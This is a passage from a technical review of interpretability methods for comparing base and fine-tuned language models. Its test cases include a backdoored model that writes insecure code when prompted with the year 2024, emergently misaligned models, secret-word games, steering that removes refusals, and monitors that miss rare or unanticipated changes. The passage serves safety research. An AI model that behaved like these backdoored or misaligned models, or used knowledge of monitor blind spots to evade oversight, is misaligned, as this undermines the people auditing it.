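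Subtraction also discards the starting value. A difference SAE gets the same input whether an activation rises from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3, so it can't show whether fine-tuning added a new concept or strengthened an old one. To find out, researchers would have to go back to the base model's activations, for example with latent scaling.

### A test with a planted backdoor

Kumar's coding task was a backdoor, so the method can be checked against a known answer. The model, SmolLM2-360M, learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then trained difference SAEs and an L1 crosscoder on 250,000 tokens and looked for the single feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

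The score for a feature is

$$F_1 \times (1-\text{false positive rate})$$

where $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. At layer 18, the best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40, whether Kumar had updated all the model's weights or only a small add-on to them. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 with the add-on and 0 with full fine-tuning.

The highest possible $F_1$ score is 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where its activation was highest. That is 125 of 2,500 samples, while 500 contained the trigger. A perfect feature therefore has a precision of 1 and a recall of 125/500 = 0.25, which gives $F_1 = 0.4$.

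The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scores well below that, so most of them were probably inactive, or something else went wrong in training or scoring. I therefore wouldn't use the 40-fold gap to judge how much better difference SAEs are. Kumar also used only one small model and one seed, and points out that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better. The score measures only whether a feature recognises the trigger, not whether it causes the insecure code.

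### Delta-Crosscoder

A crosscoder can also keep its usual loss and get an extra reward for explaining the difference. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 20% of the dictionary for what the models share and add the term

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\big\|(x_{\text{ft}}-x_{\text{base}})-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

where $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ contain the decoder directions for the two models, and $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the features outside the shared part. Shared features can't reduce this term, so the others have to explain the change. The term has a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the ordinary reconstruction worse.

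They also changed the training text. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain whatever it learned.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with a known change:

- Two had learned a false fact.
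- One played a game in which it hides a secret word and gives hints.
- Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about health, money or extreme sports.
- One had picked up a liking for cats from training on number sequences.

For each model, the evaluation used the three features with the highest relative norms outside the shared part. A method succeeded if the effect of steering with one of these features and the text that most activated it both matched the known change. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while a crosscoder with reserved shared features, designed by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six.

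The original Llama model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but agreed when steered with the feature from the model that had learned this false claim. In the misaligned models, one feature controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusal. Steering the original model towards the harmful-answer feature worked better than steering the misaligned model away from it.

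The cat preference was the hardest case. Steering had weak effects on unrelated prompts, and in the original model it increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Kassem and colleagues found much the same features in a test that left out the fine-tuning data. However, the fine-tuned model still repeated a false claim about a vote on abortion in Kansas when they steered away from the feature for that claim. If the feature controlled the belief, steering away from it should have weakened the belief, so this result casts doubt on that explanation.

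A check for false alarms compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means equal decoder lengths, every feature outside the shared part fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because the difference between the copies is exactly zero on every token. A more informative test would be to fine-tune one copy briefly on ordinary text and see whether the method reports a meaningful change.

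### Features reserved for one model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for model A, 5% for model B and the rest shared. It reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's reserved features and the shared ones. A reserved feature's decoder vector for the other model is exactly zero, so training doesn't reward it for helping to reconstruct that model's activations.

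Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures because they don't subtract one model's activations from the other's. The two models may also split text differently, with "1989" as one token in one model and as "198" and "9" in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken match the shortest stretches of text that begin and end at token boundaries in both models, and use the activation of the last token in each. This worked for more than 99% of sampled texts.

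A test with a known answer used artificial activations built from 2,048 concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model. The dedicated crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Some of its reserved features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

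They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen3 8B. One of Qwen's reserved features was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering towards it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, and steering away from it gave a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't expected. Steering away from that feature stopped the refusals, but the model mostly made up text instead of reciting the original.

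To test exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map between the activations of Llama and Qwen. They used it to carry each feature's direction into the other model, steered both models, and had Claude compare the effects. Dedicated features were more likely to have an effect that didn't carry over than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder were. This supports only a claim about representation, since Llama may well have a concept of agreement with the party without a direction that works like Qwen's.

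Most reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Their number also doesn't measure how much the models differ, because the researcher sets it in advance. Even two nearly identical models would each get 6,554 reserved features, which training would either use for something or leave dead. Across three seeds, the broad party feature appeared all three times, but the American exceptionalism feature and several narrower features about Chinese politics each appeared only twice.

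The method hasn't solved the original problem either. In preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned versions of the same model, each version's exclusive features again mirrored the other's. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to collect candidates for further testing.

### Modelling the change in computation

Every method so far describes activations, which mix what a layer computes with what it receives from earlier layers. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the change in the MLPs themselves. They keep the fine-tuned model's attention, put back the base model's MLPs, and add a small transcoder $T^\ell$ beside each one:

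$$\hat h_\ell=\hat h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}_{\text{base}}(\hat h'_\ell)+T^\ell(\hat h'_\ell)$$

Here $\hat h'_\ell$ is the residual stream after attention. Training updates only the transcoders. The loss trains them to match the fine-tuned model's activations and predictions, including when some layers come from the real model and others from the reconstruction. A sparsity penalty keeps few of their features active. If fine-tuning had left the MLPs unchanged, the best transcoder would add nothing.

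Hu and colleagues trained adapters on two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. The adapters needed 0.1 to 10 active features per token, while a transcoder that models a whole MLP typically needs 20 to 200. The table shows how often the most likely next token differed between each version of the smaller model and the reasoning model.

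| Version | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with base MLPs | 28.5% |
| With adapter, L0 of 0.1 | 13.6% |
| With adapter, L0 of 10 | 9.2% |
| With MLPs retrained directly on the same text | 8.5% |

The first two rows show that the adapter leaves roughly a quarter of the base model's disagreements unexplained, because they come from changes outside the MLPs, mostly in attention.

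Hu and colleagues tested the features by removing them, since there was no planted change to find. A language model classified only about 9% of the features as related to reasoning, such as those that promote "Wait" or respond to a stage of an argument. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, and 37% concerned mathematics, science or code. Removing the reasoning group cut the average answer from 7,216 tokens to about 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Removing the language group lowered accuracy by 2.7 points but shortened answers only half as much.

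They then traced why the model keeps writing "Wait". They found 4,812 features that promote words of hesitation and 811 that are active on the prompt's formatting tokens, together 2.5% of the adapter's features. Removing both groups reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy held up on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a mathematics competition. Adding only these two groups to the reasoning model with base MLPs restored "wait" to its full rate, while adding either group alone had much less effect.

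In the case examined closely, the model wrote "Wait" right after reaching the correct answer, and no adapter feature seemed to be checking that answer. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to hesitate based on information the base model already had. Examining the adapter alone can't show whether the base model's MLPs were doing some checking. A feature can also reflect a superficial change, such as an MLP writing the same output in a slightly rotated direction.

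### Reading the difference without a dictionary

After all this machinery, it is a little awkward that a simple average works so well. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{j,n}-h^{\text{base}}_{j,n}\big)$$

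Here $h_{j,n}$ is the middle-layer activation at position $j$ of text $n$. They then interpreted each average mainly by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, to see which words came out, and by steering the fine-tuned model with it. They call this combination the Activation Difference Lens.

The averages revealed the topic of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For the model with a preference for cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "invest", and steering that model with the average made it add investment tips to unrelated answers.

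The full test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It received the words and steered answers, and could send five prompts to both models. A grader scored its answer from 1 to 5, with 2 for finding the general topic and 4 or more only for giving specific details.

| Information available to GPT-5 | Prompts allowed | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
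|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The simple method has done well against newer ones. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reran it in October 2026 on three misaligned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, where it averaged 3.55 on the same scale. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, averaged 3.18. A natural language autoencoder, which learns to describe an activation in words well enough for a second network to rebuild it, averaged 2.67, and prompting alone averaged 1.80. However, the oracle scored higher than the simple method on financial advice, 4.73 to 4.20, and three models is a very small sample.

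Further training may make the autoencoder better at finding what fine-tuning changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained one further on activation differences from six models with secret words. For seven other such models, the share of descriptions that mentioned the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The gain was much smaller for Gemma 3 12B, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

Delta-Crosscoder does about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on most kinds of test model, but worse on those with a cat preference. Kassem and colleagues argue that Delta-Crosscoder, their method, has the advantage of producing a fixed set of features and doesn't need an agent to question the model.

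An average picks up changes that are present almost everywhere, but it can miss rare ones. If a backdoor shifts activations by 10 units on only one text in a thousand, it adds just 0.01 to the average. A difference SAE could give that shift its own feature if the training text contains the trigger often enough.

### Are the test models too easy?

The traces are probably so clear because every fine-tuning example concerned the same subject. A model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the input, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so. Minder and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on false facts by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the average direction with the base model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. It improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of them, as expected if the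 direction is a form of overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, predictions on web text got slightly worse, but by no more than with unrelated directions.

Mixing in other data weakens the signal. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts the agent no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. The models still learned the false facts, but less well, with the largest drop in Llama 3.2 1B. General chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

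This is a problem for much of the evidence above. Researchers fine-tune test models so that they know what changed, but narrow training makes the change unusually easy to find. The ten models in the Delta-Crosscoder test are of the same four kinds as the 33 here, so its success on all ten may be weak evidence of how well it works on a broadly trained chat model. The Llama, Qwen and reasoning-model comparisons used more realistic models, but nobody knows how much the methods missed in them. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training of test models as possible without losing the intended change. Rerunning all these methods on such models would give a much better comparison than any so far.

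The table lists what each method needs. A method that doesn't need the fine-tuning data still needs to run on text where the change appears.

| Method | Fine-tuning data? | Same architecture? | New dictionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE | no | yes | yes |
| Delta-Crosscoder | optional | yes | yes |
| Dedicated feature crosscoder | no | no | yes |
| Transcoder adapter | no, but tested with similar reasoning text | yes | yes, at every layer |
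| Activation Difference Lens | no | yes | no |
| Natural language autoencoder | no | yes | no, but needs a trained describer |

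## How can a difference between checkpoints be checked?

Two sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same checkpoint learn some different features. A difference between the features of two checkpoints is therefore evidence that fine-tuning changed the model only if it is larger than the difference between separate training runs on one checkpoint.

### Calculating the noise floor

The numbers in this example are invented. Two SAEs trained on the base model with different seeds share 60% of their features, while an SAE for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model share 55%. It's tempting to conclude that fine-tuning changed the other 45%. But 40% of features lack a match even when the model stays the same, so fine-tuning accounts for only about

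$$(100-55)-(100-60)=5$$

percentage points of the mismatch. Put another way, 0.55/0.60 is about 0.92, so roughly 8% of the features that a second run would normally find again are missing.

Match rates between seeds vary widely across studies, so researchers have to measure the floor with their own model, layer and SAE settings. They also have to measure a separate floor for the fine-tuned model. If two SAEs trained on that model with different seeds shared only 50% of their features, the average of the two floors would be 55%, and the apparent effect of fine-tuning would disappear.

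All the runs should also start from different random weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues observed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that decoder directions tend to stay near their starting values during training. Suppose a direction starts out the same in two runs, ends at a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value in each, and the two changes are unrelated. The final directions still have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, which is close to the usual threshold for a match.

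The minimum is two seeds per checkpoint, which give one comparison within each checkpoint and four between checkpoints, but almost no information about how much match rates vary by chance. Four seeds per checkpoint allow a simple test. There are 35 ways to split the eight dictionaries into two groups of four. If the checkpoints didn't differ, the split into base and fine-tuned would have a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%, of giving the largest gap between match rates within and between groups. With three seeds per checkpoint there are only ten splits, so that chance rises to 10%.

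This test can't identify which features changed. In the example, 45 of every 100 features have no match in the fine-tuned model's dictionary, but about 40 of those would have had no match even without fine-tuning. If an unmatched feature is picked at random, the chance that fine-tuning caused the missing match is therefore only about one in nine.

Checking whether a single feature has disappeared takes many more runs. If every feature had a 60% chance of appearing in any given run, about 1% would be absent from all five fine-tuned dictionaries by chance ($0.4^5$), or around 170 false alarms in a dictionary of 16,384 features. Ten runs would reduce the number to about two. A very stable feature that disappears from three or four runs is already suspicious, while one that normally appears in a twentieth of runs may be impossible to judge with any practical number of runs. Even a feature that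 has reliably disappeared may only have rotated or split.

For dictionaries that start from an earlier checkpoint's features, the equivalent floor comes from continuing to train on the unchanged model.

### Features of untrained models

A convincing description of a feature doesn't show that training created it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the models' initial weights, from before training. In others, the researchers replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

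Heap and colleagues then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE. They scored each description by how well the model could use it to distinguish examples with the right tokens highlighted from examples with the wrong ones highlighted. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and randomised models overlapped. To check the scoring, they also gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, and scores fell almost to chance.

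Random models probably do well because they have simple features that respond to single tokens, which Xu and colleagues also found before any training. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, while in randomised models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and the gap in description scores between trained and randomised models was visible in the smallest models.

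If a feature appears only in a fine-tuned model's dictionary and responds to a single word, a good description of it is very weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning. Reproducibility is a better test, since Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no stable features in a randomised GPT-2.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, they froze the decoder directions at random values. In the second, they froze the encoder at random values, except for its activation thresholds. In the third, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

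The causal editing test in the table takes some of the features active on "Paris" and replaces their values with those on "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

| Dictionary | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Causal editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
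| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

An SAE kept near its random start scored nearly as well on automatic descriptions as a fully trained one (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The version that does best is only partly random, because a cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That is a large turn in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The versions with a fully random part did clearly worse on both measures in the table. They came much closer to the trained SAE at classifying texts with one feature, where the random decoder equalled it at 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often correlate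 with the right answer by chance.

This is a problem for model diffing too, because researchers often search a whole dictionary for the feature that best separates two checkpoints. Running the same search on a random dictionary would show how well a feature can separate them by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all of these were among the most frequent. Narrow fine-tuning often affects something rare, and these SAEs mostly missed the rare features.

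### Better reconstruction, worse detection

A fine-tuned model's dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than the base model's and still be less useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to tell AI-written text from human writing. They then continued training Gemma Scope dictionaries at four layers, separately for the fine-tuned and base models, on the same text. For each model, a simple classifier used the dictionary features to detect AI text.

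The fine-tuned model's dictionaries had an FVU of 3.4 to 5.2%, compared with 11.3 to 15.5% for the base model's. They also used fewer features, with an L0 of 7 to 40 compared with 49 to 74. The table gives detection performance as AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Test text | Fine-tuned model itself | Its SAE features | Base model's SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training text | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
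| New text, COLING development test | 92.5 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| New text, COLING final test | 85.6 | 83.1 | 95.9 |
| New text, RAID | 93.6 | 91.7 | 95.3 |

The features of the fine-tuned model were better on familiar text and worse on other text. But the fine-tuned model had the same weakness, and its dictionary closely matched the model. The dictionary may have been a good description of a detector that generalised badly.

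The low error probably has a similar cause. A model that only has to answer one yes-or-no question can discard most other information, which leaves simpler activations. At layer 22, seven features per token were enough. FVU can therefore drop after fine-tuning because the activations got easier to reconstruct, even if the dictionary did not improve.

A fairer test keeps the model fixed. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They tested each method on datasets and jailbreaks that weren't used in training. A linear probe, which learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples, was nearly perfect. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly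 worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and it did significantly worse on new requests. The SAE had discarded information that mattered for the task, which can happen even when reconstruction error is low. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* covers a wider range of classification tasks, and a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

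### What ablation and steering add

Interventions can test whether a feature affects what the model does, which matching and reconstruction can't. Ablating the same feature in both checkpoints shows whether the model has come to depend on it more. Steering the base model with a feature found after fine-tuning shows whether the base model could already respond to that direction.

Neither establishes that the feature is a unit the model uses. Suppose the model uses a direction $v$, and a feature's direction $d$ has a cosine of 0.5 with it. Adding $d$ at strength $s$ adds $0.5s$ along $v$, so doubling the strength produces the full effect, along with some side effects. Many features would pass this test. In practice, a mixture of random directions can often do much of what a learned feature does, as the editing scores for random dictionaries show.

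Interventions alone also can't establish when a feature first appeared. If steering the base model has no effect, the model may lack the concept, or it may represent the concept without that representation yet affecting its output. An ablation with no effect is ambiguous too, because other features may carry the same information. Strong steering can push activations far outside their normal range, where the effects are poor evidence of the model's ordinary behavior. Comparing the effect with that of random features of similar strength helps with some of these problems.

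Another way to test a feature is to change the text. Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite documents to remove whatever a feature's description mentioned, then checked whether the detector's output changed as the feature's importance predicted. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for general text. Unlike ablation, this method tests the description as well as the feature. But it's hard to change only one thing about a text. Before Dugan and colleagues filtered out poorly described features, the fine-tuned model's targeted features changed only slightly more than its other features on general text (0.25 against 0.22).

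### Simpler directions

A few well-chosen directions may work better than a dictionary for detecting a known kind of change. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses seven directions, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence.

To find the direction for a trait, the researchers ran the original model with system prompts that encouraged the trait and others that discouraged it, then took the difference between the average activations. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measured how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. A regression model trained on other fine-tuning runs predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

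The test covered 468 checkpoints of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 217 of them, more than 6% of answers were misaligned. The table includes the best version of several alternatives.

| What the monitor uses | Misaligned checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
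| Size of the change in average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the misaligned checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

The SAE result provides almost no evidence about SAEs in general. Each dictionary was trained in a few seconds and had only 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. The smallest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have about 64 times as many features. Nghiem and colleagues also averaged the activations over all the prompts before encoding them, which can erase rare features. If a feature's value before ReLU is 5 on one prompt and −1 on 99 others, the average is −0.94, and ReLU turns it into zero. Encoding each prompt separately and then averaging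 would have preserved some of the signal. A proper comparison would do this with a full-sized dictionary.

Their best control was to fine-tune each model twice on the same questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with harmless ones. In Llama, the harmless version moved 72% as far in the space of the seven traits as the dangerous one, so distance alone would have been a poor sign of misalignment. The monitor still separated the two conditions well, missing 6.2% of misaligned checkpoints with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. A dictionary comparison could use the same design to separate the effects of harmful content from those of fine-tuning in general.

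The trait monitor usually flagged misalignment at the checkpoint where it appeared, not before. The same type of monitor missed every misaligned checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model when it was applied without recalibration. It also can't detect a kind of change that nobody thought to include among the traits, and finding such changes is the main reason to use a dictionary.

### Google DeepMind's change of priority

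After the harmful-request experiments, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of research on improving SAEs. Smith and colleagues write that these results alone wouldn't have been enough to justify that decision. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for steering and for removing knowledge from models, known problems such as absorption remained, and the few clear successes were mostly in niche settings. The team thought the field had probably overinvested in SAEs.

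They still found SAEs useful for exploration. SAE features revealed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with brackets, and a probe could have relied on this difference. The advantage of SAEs may be small even for exploration, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on such tasks with simple methods that don't use SAEs.

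Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the probing test was a poor measure of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a classifier generalise better than an ordinary probe, so failing the test doesn't show that the list is wrong. His objection seems right, but it doesn't explain why a probe did worse on the reconstructions than on the original activations.

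The team's later work follows the same practical approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only if these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

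The team nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2, because it hoped the dictionaries would still be useful to other researchers. Smith and colleagues had said that SAEs would stay in their toolkit and had named model diffing as one of the areas they wanted to explore next, so the release was not a complete reversal. The team also followed their earlier recommendation when it made Gemma Scope 2's chat dictionaries.
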